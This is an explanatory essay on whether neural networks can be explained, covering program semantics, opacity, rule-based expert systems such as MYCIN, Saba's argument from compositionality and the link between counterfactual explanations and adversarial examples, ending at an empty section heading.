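# Why neural networks are hard to explain, and what this means for trust and adversarial attacks

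## What does it mean to call a neural network a black box without formal semantics?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a computer sets by working through examples. Such networks score loan applications, classify medical images, steer cars and generate the text of chatbots. People often call them black boxes, meaning that an observer can see the inputs and outputs but does not understand how one leads to the other. Some critics say that nobody can explain a neural network's decisions because it lacks a formal semantics, which is a mathematical definition of what each expression or state of a computation means. Programming languages have a formal semantics, and people can use it to prove claims about how a computation behaves. Critics often add that this lack also lets attackers fool neural networks with tiny changes to the input and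 leaves nobody with good grounds for trusting them.

The claim that neural networks have no formal semantics is false if taken literally. Critics who say this mean something more defensible, which is easier to state precisely using a network small enough to compute by hand.

### A small loan network

Suppose a bank describes each applicant by two numbers, income (x1) and existing debt (x2), both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its network computes:

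- h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = h1 − 3·h2 − 0.5

The bank approves the loan if y is above 0. ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", turns any negative number into 0 and leaves every other number unchanged. The two intermediate quantities h1 and h2 are hidden units, and the number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. The multipliers are the network's weights, and the constant −0.5 is a bias.

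An applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.5 gets h1 = 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. For h2, ReLU turns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 into 0, so y = 0.7 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the bank approves. An applicant with the same income but a debt of 0.8 gets h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0.2, so y = 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.7, and the bank refuses.

Bigger networks repeat these operations in more layers, applied one after another. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write the activations of layer i as z(i) = σ(W(i)·z(i−1) + b(i)), where z(i−1) holds the activations of the previous layer, W(i) is a table of weights, b(i) is a list of biases, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

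A real neural network's weights are set by training, not chosen by hand. Training starts with random weights and a set of examples with known answers, such as past borrowers who did or did not repay. A program runs the examples through the network and uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, moves every weight a little that way, and repeats. This method requires a function that is differentiable with respect to its weights. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, lists differentiability as one of the two main properties of neural networks. The other is their huge number of parameters (weights and biases), which had reached the trillions by then.

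Suppose the approved applicant in the loan network later defaulted, so y should have been lower. The adjustment could cut the weight from income to h1 from 2 to 1.9. Since the applicant's income is 0.6, this lowers h1 to 0.64 and y to 0.14. The weights leading into h2 stay the same, because changing them slightly would still leave h2 at 0 for this applicant. Nothing in the procedure refers to what h1 or h2 might stand for.

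### Three kinds of program semantics

Computer scientists have worked since at least the 1960s on what it means for a program to mean something. Nielson and Nielson (1992), in *Semantics with Applications*, set out the three classic approaches, operational, denotational and axiomatic. Each of them can treat the same line of code, which is the first unit of the loan network written as a program:

`h1 := max(0, 2*x1 - x2)`

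The symbol `:=` tells the machine to work out the value on the right and store it under the name on the left.

Operational semantics defines the meaning of the line by the computation it causes. The machine begins in a state, which records the value of each variable, for example x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.5, h1 = 0. It doubles 0.6, subtracts 0.5, compares the result with 0, and ends in the state x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.5, h1 = 0.7. Nielson and Nielson point out that this description is already an abstraction, since it ignores where in memory the variables are stored.

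In denotational semantics, only the effect counts. The line denotes a function that takes any state and returns the same state, except that h1 now has the value max(0, 2·x1 − x2). Two lines in sequence denote the two functions applied in turn. Scott and Strachey (1971), in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages*, introduced the idea through the difference between numerals, which are marks on paper, and the numbers they denote. The binary numeral 1 denotes one. Writing a 0 after a numeral doubles its value, and writing a 1 doubles it and adds one, so 10 denotes two and 101 denotes five. The meaning of the whole thus comes from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. This property is called compositionality. With this definition, one can prove that the schoolroom method of adding digit by digit gives the right sum. Scott and Strachey say that the question of whether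 it does "did not even make sense" before.

The axiomatic approach dates from Hoare's 1969 paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. Hoare wrote P {Q} R for the claim that if the assertion P is true before program Q runs, then R will be true when it finishes. His axiom for assignments works backwards from the assertion wanted afterwards, replacing the variable with the expression assigned to it. Suppose the wanted assertion is h1 = 0. Replacing h1 gives max(0, 2·x1 − x2) = 0, which holds exactly when x2 is at least 2·x1. This proves, without testing any applicants, that the unit produces 0 for all of the infinitely many possible applicants whose debt is at least twice their income.

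### Function, interpretation and specification

All three treatments also apply to the rest of the loan network and, in principle, to a network with trillions of weights, though they would be impossibly long to write out. Hoare's paper opens with the claim that one can in principle deduce every consequence of running a program from its text, and this includes the program that runs a neural network. A network therefore has an exact mathematical semantics, because it denotes a function from inputs to outputs. If the critics have a valid objection, it must be about something other than a lack of formal semantics.

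A network lacks an agreed interpretation of its intermediate values. Nielson and Nielson's running example is the program `z:=x; x:=y; y:=z`, which swaps x and y. Anyone who reads it can see that the programmer used z to keep the old value of x while the program overwrites x. In the network, h1 = 0.7 is arithmetically twice the income less the debt. A reader might interpret h1 as "room to repay" and h2 as "debt in excess of income", but training fixed neither interpretation, and a loan officer could reasonably dispute both. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a post for Communications of the ACM, the AI researcher Walid Saba argues that in large networks a single hidden unit does not refer to anything people have a concept for, though a group of units together may represent some feature such as a cat's whiskers.

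Lacking an agreed interpretation is different from being impossible to interpret. Bollig (2025), in *A Brief Account of Explainability, Interpretability, and Verifiability in AI*, compares two ways of deciding whether to invite a job candidate with scores x1 and x2. A readable program takes the larger score and invites the candidate if it is at least 5. A small network does nearly the same with these formulas:

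- z1 = ReLU(0.33·x1 + 0.20·x2)
- z2 = ReLU(−0.1·x1 + 1.13·x2)
- z3 = ReLU(1.03·x1 − 1.03·x2)
- y = 0.24·z1 + 0.84·z2 + 0.97·z3 + 0.07

Scores of 3 and 2 give 3.049, and scores of 4 and 9 give 9.026. When the weights are multiplied out for candidates where z1 and z2 are positive, the x1 terms from those two units almost cancel, and the x2 terms add up to 0.997·x2. The result is roughly x2 plus ReLU(x1 − x2), which is the second score plus any amount by which the first exceeds it, and so equals the larger of the two. A few lines of algebra recover this meaning from weights that look arbitrary, even though nobody wrote it into them. It is much harder to say whether anything similar works on a network a billion times the size.

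Neural networks also usually lack a complete specification, a precise statement of what the system must do that somebody can check its behaviour against. Bollig's interview network does have one, the readable program. Given the scores 4.7 and 0, the program rejects the candidate because the larger score is only 4.7, but the network returns about 5.14 and the candidate gets an interview. This is definitely an error because it contradicts the specification. Nobody can show that the loan network is wrong in the same way, because nobody has written down which applicants should get a loan.

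Hoare's methods can prove a program correct, provided that its user's intentions "can be described rigorously" as assertions about the values of variables. His example, a routine that divides x by y, meets this condition because the quotient q and remainder r must satisfy x = r + y·q, with r smaller than y. The condition is harder to meet for a car that must recognise a pedestrian. The software company Galois observes that the rule "there is danger if the crosswalk contains a pedestrian" is trivial to write in logic, but "pedestrian" is hard to define. A definition would have to settle whether a person on a scooter counts, or a life-size photograph on the side of a bus. Kwiatkowska and Zhang similarly describe traffic signs as a complex problem to specify as well as to solve. Engineers tend to use neural networks in these cases, with labelled examples replacing the definition nobody could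 write.

A network can still be partially specified. Kwiatkowska and Zhang state properties of networks in the same form as Hoare's, pairing a condition on the inputs with a condition on the outputs. For example, one can require that more debt never turn a refusal into an approval. Other research supplies the missing interpretation by design, such as *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022), which maps the states of a network to statements in a logic.

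A network can have a specification without an interpretation, and vice versa. The interview network was fully specified before anyone had worked out what its units were doing. The loan network's units seem easy to interpret, but there is no standard for judging whether the network is correct.

### Secret, too large, or uninterpreted

One reason the refused applicant may face a black box is that the bank could find out why the system refused her but does not tell her. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls this "shallow opacity" and treats it as a matter of power, since the institution "could find a justification, if it wanted". This kind of secrecy is possible with any software, or with a human committee.

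A system may also be called a black box because it is too large to follow, even if it is open to inspection. Looking at a trillion weights at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. But size is also an obstacle with conventional software, where no engineer has read every line of a large operating system.

In the remaining sense, a black box is a system that is *uninterpreted*. The loan network is three lines long and printed above in full, so it is neither secret nor large, but what h1 stands for is still an open question. The complaint about semantics concerns this sense. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, divides opacity slightly differently, into secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the scale and character of machine learning itself. Larsson et al. (2022), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, quote her description of a mismatch between the mathematics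 of these algorithms and "human styles of semantic interpretation". Her last category thus combines size and lack of interpretation, which are worth separating because faster computers help with size but not obviously with interpretation. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, list eight sources of opacity, and they too hold that there is no single best way to make a system transparent.

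In all of these, opacity is relative to a person. By the standard definition, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009 and Müller quotes, a process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies this to neural networks. Developers can usually read off the learned weights, but many other people need to know something else, and a full list of weights would not help them. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, also tie opacity to the user's purposes, and they complain that most researchers compare a system with ones they assume to be transparent, such as linear regression, without defining opacity.

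Some writers make a much stronger claim. Müller reserves the term "deep opacity" for cases where even experts could not possibly find out what a system might do. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes any system based on neural networks as opaque in principle as well as in practice. That does not hold for every network, since a little algebra was enough to explain Bollig's interview network. If large networks are opaque in principle, it must be because of their size or what they learn in training, and that claim needs a separate argument.

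### Explanation, attack and trust

In this debate, an explanation is an account that lets a person understand why a system gave a particular output. People expect different things from an explanation. Müller points out that someone who asks why a bank turned down a credit card application usually wants a justification, meaning reasons that would make the decision fair, and will not be satisfied by a list of causes. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over whether networks are explainable to such differences in expectations. Researchers who would accept a list of the input features that mattered say networks are explainable, while those who expect an account of how the system used those features are more doubtful.

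An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what actually produced the output. A loan officer might say that the applicant with debt 0.8, whose score was −0.7, was refused only because her debt exceeded her income, which is what h2 measures. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because with h2 set to 0 her score would still be 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, a refusal.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classified as green after a single pixel had turned green. In their formal definition, a network is robust at an input with a known correct label if it gives that label to every input within a small distance ε. Any input in that region that the network labels differently is an adversarial example. The definition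 assumes that the right answer stays the same throughout the region, which is itself a small piece of specification. This assumption is safe enough for a red light with one altered pixel. On the loan network, shifting the approved applicant by 0.06 in each number, to income 0.54 and debt 0.56, lowers y to −0.04, and the loan is refused. Without a specification, we can't tell whether that refusal is a mistake or a correct decision about someone just over the line.

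Trust in a system is warranted when it rests on evidence that the system will do what people rely on it to do. This is different from feeling confident in the system, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang warn that people are naturally inclined to trust automation too much. Hoare thought the best evidence was proof. Once the correctness of a program, its compiler and the hardware had been established, users could "place great reliance on the results".

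We can use these terms to split the critics' complaint into three claims. The first is that a network can't be explained if it lacks semantics. Saba takes the slogan "there can be no explanation without semantics" from a 2020 paper by Kieran Browne and Ben Swift. They left open the possibility of extracting whatever semantics the hidden layers might contain. Saba thinks this cannot succeed, and in a later post, *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, he rules out explainability for purely neural systems. Networks do have a semantics as functions, so the claim must be about interpretation. Whether it holds depends on whether interpretations can be found and whether every worthwhile explanation needs one.

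The claim that missing semantics *causes* adversarial vulnerability goes further than the more common and cautious view in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that successful attacks cast doubt on the decision process a network has learned. To support the causal claim, one would want evidence that systems whose internal values people can interpret withstand attacks better than equally accurate systems whose internal values people can't interpret.

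A final claim is that missing semantics undermines trust. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* holds that wide public trust requires explanations people can understand, and *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* adds that opacity can make a system unpredictable to its users and its use potentially negligent. Experiments on people can test whether they trust an opaque system less, but whether they have less reason to trust it depends on what other evidence of its reliability is available. A bank with thirty years of repayment records, for example, might have plenty of evidence without knowing what h1 means.

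## How does a symbolic system explain a conclusion?

A symbolic system stores information as statements that people can read and reaches conclusions by applying explicit rules to them. The bank could use one in place of its loan network. Suppose its loan officers write three rules:

- Rule 1: if an applicant can afford the loan and has a good repayment record, approve the loan.
- Rule 2: if an applicant's income is greater than their debt, they can afford the loan.
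- Rule 3: if an applicant has repaid an earlier loan, they have a good repayment record.

Ana has an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.5, like the applicant the network approved, and she has repaid a car loan. The system approves her too. Its derivation, the sequence of steps from premises to conclusion with a stated rule behind each step, forms a tree:

- Approve Ana's loan (Rule 1)
  - Ana can afford the loan (Rule 2)
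    - Ana's income of 0.6 is greater than her debt of 0.5 (application form)
  - Ana has a good repayment record (Rule 3)
    - Ana has repaid an earlier loan (bank's files)

Each line follows from the lines indented beneath it. Every line except the decision at the top is a plain claim about Ana that a loan officer could confirm or dispute.

### Questions and repairs

If Ana asks how the system reached its decision, it can show her Rule 1 and the two conditions that Rule 1 needed. If she then asks how it concluded that she has a good repayment record, it can show her Rule 3 and the car loan. "Why" questions go up the tree instead. Suppose the bank's files are incomplete, so the system asks a clerk whether Ana has repaid an earlier loan. If the clerk asks why, the system cites Rule 3, which uses this fact to establish her repayment record. A second "why" leads to Rule 1, and a third leads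 to the original request for a decision. *Knowledge Representation Issues*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes both procedures and points out that the user doesn't have to know anything about the actual computation.

The same tree helps people find mistakes. Ben's income is well above his debt, and he has repaid an earlier loan, but only after missing eight instalments. The system approves him, but a loan officer thinks this is wrong. *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, from the same textbook, gives a method for finding the error. The officer starts at the top and checks whether each condition is true. Ben can afford the loan, but he does not have a good repayment record, so the officer moves down to that line. The system derived it with Rule 3, whose only condition is that Ben has repaid an earlier loan. That condition is true and the conclusion is false, so Rule 3 must be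 wrong. The officer changes it to "has repaid an earlier loan on time". Ana's approval stands as long as she paid on time.

Sometimes the system fails to reach a conclusion that it should have reached, so there is no tree to inspect. Chloe has never borrowed money but has paid her rent on time for ten years. The officer thinks she deserves a loan, and looks for a condition that she meets but the system can't derive. That condition is a good repayment record, which no existing rule gives her, so the officer adds a rule about rent. In both cases, the person making the repair has to know about lending but not programming.

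### MYCIN

The best-known early system of this kind was MYCIN, a 1970s program that used about 450 rules to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how it answered doctors' questions. Under one rule, if an organism was round and tested negative on the Gram stain, a laboratory dye test, MYCIN concluded with a certainty factor of 0.8 that it was *Neisseria*. The certainty factor measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions are definitely true.

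MYCIN's builders built every rule from a library of 60 basic components and gave each component an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English. During a consultation, it also kept a "history tree" of its goals. For each goal, the tree recorded which questions and rules MYCIN had tried, whether each rule had succeeded, and if not, why.

In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It listed what it had already established, including that the organism was rod-shaped and Gram-negative, and printed the rule it was trying to apply. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN printed the next rule up, which used the category to identify the organism. The doctor then typed HOW to ask where the Gram stain result had come from,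 and MYCIN replied, "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor had answered.

These explanations were faithful because the program built them from the same rules and records that produced its conclusions. A doctor who disagreed with the advice could find the first step they thought was wrong.

### The reasons behind the rules

MYCIN could show which rule it had used, but not why anyone should believe the rule. This became a practical problem when William Clancey, one of its developers, tried to teach medical students from its rules with a tutoring program called GUIDON. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. Neither fact appears in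 the rule, and MYCIN worked well without them.

Clancey found that other medical knowledge was missing. Nothing in the rule base stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Some rules checked whether a patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism, but MYCIN had no record that the age check was there only to avoid a pointless question. It also could not explain why it established that an infection was meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, because the rule's author had chosen that order and the reason was not in the program. In other cases the order had no medical reason, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them.

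Clancey reports that physicians often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, so they couldn't always have written down their reasons. A causal explanation also has no natural end. Explaining the tetracycline rule fully would soon lead to the theory of chemical bonds, but most people are satisfied once they hear about the drug's effect on teeth. Rewriting the rules as a model of disease might also have made MYCIN worse at diagnosis, since experts often go straight from symptoms to likely causes. By the time of *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey no longer thought that such reasons prove a rule correct. He saw them as accounts, given afterwards, of why somebody had written the rule, which could help others interpret and improve it.

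*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) tried to capture the reasons while a program was being designed. Swartout's test case was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. The program reduced the dose for patients with high blood calcium. If a doctor asked why it needed the calcium level, its only explanation was that it was checking "sensitivity due to calcium" as a step towards beginning therapy. Swartout compares such programs to a cook who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

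His solution was to have another program write the digitalis advisor and record how it did so. This program started with medical facts, such as that high calcium and digitalis each make it more likely that the wrong part of the heart will set its rhythm. It also had general principles of treatment. One was to reduce a drug's dose if the patient has a condition that worsens the drug's dangerous effects. The program matched this principle against the facts, found two such conditions, high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a step to check for each. When a doctor asked why the new advisor needed the potassium level, it could explain that low potassium and digitalis both disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way, and that together they might cause ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm.

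Having to supply reasons also exposed a medical error. The old advisor treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. Myxedema did not meet the requirements of the new principle, so Swartout went back to the medical literature. He found that the disease instead slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body.

XPLAIN rebuilt only parts of the old advisor, and its justifications stopped at the medical facts Swartout gave it. It also couldn't clear up confusion about what its terms meant. In trials of the old program, one user wondered whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but not changing. Swartout considered recovering the reasons from a finished program instead, but expected this to be harder because it would take about as much background knowledge as writing the program, and the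 same code might fit several different reasons.

### What soundness guarantees

A method of reasoning is sound if true premises always lead to true conclusions. The premises here include the rules as well as the facts about the applicant, so the officer could be sure of finding a false rule or fact behind the false claim about Ben's repayment record. MYCIN's users could not be sure of this, because a conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.8 can be false even if every condition is true.

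Soundness does not guarantee that the premises are true. If Ana had overstated her income, the system would still derive that she can afford the loan, and every step would be valid. Soundness also does not guarantee that the symbols refer to what their names suggest, a problem the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about in 1976. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his advice that researchers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether they can still convince anyone that it understands something. *Truly Part of You* quotes him applying the same test to a program that represents happiness as a "state of mind", which looks much less impressive as "G1073".

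If "G1073" replaced "has a good repayment record" throughout the bank's rules, the system would approve the same people by the same steps. In that respect, the phrase is like the hidden unit h1 in the loan network. But the officers who wrote the phrase meant something by it, and other people can check whether the rules fit that meaning. The officer who found the error in Rule 3 did so by judging that Ben's record was not good, which would have been impossible if the rule had contained only "G1073" in place of the phrase.

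### A proof too long to understand

People may be unable to understand a derivation even if every premise is true and every symbol is clear. An extreme example involves Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the positive whole numbers can all be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is impossible. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't.

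*The Science of Brute Force* illustrates the method with a much smaller problem, which is to colour each number from 1 to 9 red or blue so that no sum a + b = c, with a smaller than b, is all one colour. Suppose 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3, and 4 must be red, because 1 + 3 = 4. Since 2 + 4 = 6, 6 must be blue. That forces 7 and 9 to be red, because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9. But now 2 + 7 = 9 is all red, so 1 and 3 can't both be blue. Five more cases like this one rule out the rest of the 512 possible colourings.

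There are 2 to the power of 7,825 ways to colour the numbers in the larger problem. Heule and colleagues had a computer divide these into a million cases, and then into billions of smaller ones. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. A separate program checked the proof in about 16,000 hours of processor time. The team also published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can reconstruct the proof and check it. The program that translated the problem into logic is 19 lines long, so a person can check it by hand.

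Every variable in this proof has an exact meaning, which is the colour of one number. But Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. They could partly explain why 7,825 is the limit. In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, while 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so giving 7,825 either colour would complete a triple of a single colour. This is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain why those four numbers must be coloured that way, and the only known answer was the computer's search. *How hard really is SAT* (2016) lists all seven triples that contain 7,825 and finds nothing in them that "shouts why" 7,825 is the barrier.

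Heule and colleagues left open whether a human-readable proof exists. *The Science of Brute Force* argues that for difficult questions about safety and security, knowing the answer matters more than understanding it, provided we can trust it. Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025) reports that some of Heule's proofs have been called "disgusting". These proofs show that a clear semantics and a correct derivation are not enough for human understanding.

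### What a network would have to match

Before a neural network could explain its decisions the way the bank's three rules do, its parts would need names that people agree on and can use to judge whether a step is right. The loan network's hidden units don't have such names.

The network would also need steps that a stated rule justifies. In one sense it already has them, since arithmetic justifies the step from an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.5 to h1 = 0.7. But a loan officer can't dispute that step the way she can dispute the claim that Ben has a good repayment record. The network can also provide a trace, because anyone can write down all its activations and redo the calculation. This would confirm that the computer had followed the weights correctly, but it wouldn't show whether Ana should get a loan.

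Finally, it would need to allow local repairs, which correct one mistake without disturbing unrelated decisions. Rule-based systems don't always allow this either. Swartout observed that changing a method can be quite difficult in expert systems that mix facts about the subject with instructions for what to do. But the loan network is much worse in this respect than the bank's rules. After an applicant defaulted, a training adjustment cut the network's income weight to 1.9. The network would still approve that applicant, but the score of someone with income 0.5 and debt 0.49 would fall from 0.01 to −0.04, so it would refuse a person who had nothing to do with the mistake.

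## Does the lack of compositional meaning make neural networks unexplainable?

The bank can write out every calculation behind a loan decision, but none of the calculations is a claim that a loan officer could dispute. Some critics think no amount of research will change this. Walid Saba makes the most explicit argument for this view. He built the argument from a 1988 paper about the human mind and a 2020 paper about images that fool neural networks.

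### Thoughts with parts

In the older paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionists are wrong to explain thinking as activity in a neural network, because thoughts have parts and the states of such a network do not.

Their simplest example compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". In the network, one unit stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and a connection lets the first switch on the second. The symbolic machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever "P and Q" appears there, it writes P. The same rule lets it infer C from "C and D", while the network would need two more units and another connection. The expression "A and B" has "A" as one of its parts, but the unit for "A and B" has no part that means A. A researcher can write "A and B" next to the unit on a diagram, but the label has no effect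 on how the network runs.

People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", a property Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity. We would expect this if people build both thoughts from the same parts. If each thought had its own unit, a person could have one without the other, just as a tourist can memorise a single sentence from a phrase book.

Fodor and Pylyshyn show that giving the network units for roles, such as John-as-agent and Mary-as-patient, does not fix the problem for sentences with two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" switch on the same units, those for John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as patients, loving, and hating. Adding a unit for each combination, such as John-as-lover-of-Mary, would take roughly as many units as there are sentences.

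They say that both sides assign meaning to something, and that connectionists assign it to units or groups of units, so they do not conclude that networks lack meaning. They also accept that a network can run a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits do. They object to the network as a theory of thought, and explaining a bank's decisions to its customers is a different problem.

### One formula for explanations and attacks

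Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, started from counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues proposed these in 2018 for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. To find such an explanation, a program solves this problem:

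minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ y

Here x is the original input, f is the network, y is its original output and y′ is the desired new output. The function d measures how far the changed input x′ is from x. Browne and Swift point out that attackers solve the same problem to make adversarial examples.

The applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.8 scored −0.7 on the loan network. While both hidden units are above 0, as they are for her, the score equals 5·x1 − 4·x2 − 0.5. If d adds up the sizes of the changes, the smallest change that gets her approved is to raise her income to just over 0.74 and leave her debt alone. If d is straight-line distance, the nearest approved applicant has an income of about 0.69 and a debt of about 0.73. Both explanations are true of the network, and the bank's choice of d determines which one she gets.

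When the input is a photograph, the same procedure returns a list of altered pixels, which nobody would accept as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons for the difference. First, they said that attackers usually make tiny changes to many inputs, whereas a good explanation changes only a few. Browne and Swift reply that Su and colleagues fooled networks by changing a single pixel. Second, Wachter and colleagues said that doctored images do not belong to any possible world, but some of these images still fool networks after being printed and photographed.

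Browne and Swift think the difference lies in what the changed numbers mean. Applicants know what income is, and they may reasonably think it relevant to a loan. The redness of one pixel has no such connection to whether a picture shows a building. A counterfactual can also be informative when it reveals a bad reason. If changing an applicant's race would have changed a hiring decision, people have grounds to reject the decision.

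Adversarial examples also differ in that they have to produce a *wrong* output, and the formula doesn't include whether an output is correct. If the applicant's income really rose to 0.75, approving her might be the correct decision. Browne and Swift's main point still holds, since the redness of a pixel would be a poor explanation even if the new label were correct. But because the formula leaves out correctness, sharing it is not enough to show that missing meaning *causes* adversarial examples.

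Browne and Swift also describe what a better explanation of an image classifier might look like. In their invented example, hidden neuron 41435 usually responds to hubcaps. The network labelled a picture "building" because this neuron's activation was 0.32, and would have labelled it "car" if the activation had been 0.87. Researchers would have to discover what hidden units mean to give explanations like this, and Browne and Swift say they should "concede defeat" if they cannot.

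### Saba's argument

Saba recommends conceding defeat. In his post on explainable AI for Communications of the ACM, he imagines that neuron 41435 has two inputs, each with a weight. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights would produce 0.87, so the number doesn't show where it came from. Saba regards explanation as "inference in reverse", which means working back from a decision to what produced it. His argument runs as follows:

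- There can be no explanation without semantics.
- There can be no semantics without invertible compositionality, meaning that one can get back from a whole to the parts that made it.
- Composition in neural networks is irreversible.
- Therefore, nobody can explain a neural network.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "semantics" means the same thing throughout.

The loan network is a good test of the claim that composition is irreversible. Ana's income of 0.6 and debt of 0.5 give h1 = 0.7. An income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.3 also give 0.7, so Saba is right that the inputs can't be recovered from the value alone. But the bank also has her application form, and the weights stay fixed after training. Her h2 is 0 because her debt is below her income, so her score of 0.2 is 1.2 for her income, minus 0.5 for her debt, minus the constant 0.5. The bank can therefore explain the whole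 score in terms of the original inputs.

When both units are above 0, the bank could work out an applicant's income and debt from their values, without the form. The income is h1 + h2, and the debt is h1 + 2h2. The refused applicant has h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0.2, so the income is 0.6 and the debt is 0.8.

Symbolic systems also need records to explain their results. In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Saba compares a symbolic agent and a network that both evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). He says the symbolic agent can explain its answer because it knows how addition and multiplication work. But the answer, 21, could equally have come from 20 + 1, so the agent can explain where it came from only if it still has the expression and the steps. Elsewhere in Communications of the ACM, Saba calls such a record a "semantic map" and gives the example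 of a computation graph, which shows how each operation feeds into the next. Programmers can draw such a graph for a neural network too, and training software uses one to calculate how each weight affected the loss.

In many language models, the activations are enough to identify the input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. It proves that if a transformer uses sufficiently smooth functions and starts training from random weights, two different prompts will almost surely never produce the same final activations. The paper also reports billions of comparisons between prompts' activations on six models, with no matches. Its algorithm recovers a prompt from the activations at each position in one layer. It tries words or word fragments in the first position until one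 reproduces the recorded activations, then repeats this for each later position.

The proof doesn't cover functions with a sharp corner, such as ReLU, which is why Ana and the applicant with income 0.5 can have identical hidden activations. It also excludes some models that store rounded numbers. For models that meet the conditions, including OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the remaining difficulty as computing the one correct answer efficiently.

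So composition in networks is sometimes reversible. But being able to run a computation backwards is not enough to explain it. For example, a user who asks why a chatbot gave her some advice will not be satisfied with a copy of the question that prompted it.

A semantics doesn't have to be invertible either. In Scott and Strachey's treatment of binary numerals, 1, 01 and 001 all denote the number one. Nobody can tell from the number which numeral someone wrote, but the rules still give every numeral a meaning based on its parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn also define compositional meaning from parts to whole, but they require the parts to be physically present in the expression.

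The premise that explanation needs semantics is more plausible, but it depends on what must have a meaning. The refused applicant can understand that an income of 0.75 would have got her the loan, even if nobody knows what h1 stands for. Browne and Swift accept explanations like this when the inputs are meaningful, so their paper doesn't support Saba's conclusion that no network can be explained. The loan explanation still leaves out how the network reached its decision.

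Saba's premises also use "semantics" in different ways. For Browne and Swift, whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with whiskers, and they allow such meanings to be fuzzy. A unit could pass that test without being composed of meaningful parts, so Saba's requirement of such a structure is much stronger.

The argument would be stronger without reversibility. It could rest instead on the claims that explaining *how* a network reached a decision requires intermediate steps that people can understand and judge, and that a network's steps are numbers without an agreed meaning. That is a serious objection to the loan network as it stands. But to show that explanation is impossible, Saba would need to show that nobody could find meanings for those steps. He argues that nobody could, because the network loses the individual parts once it combines them.

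### Smolensky's reply

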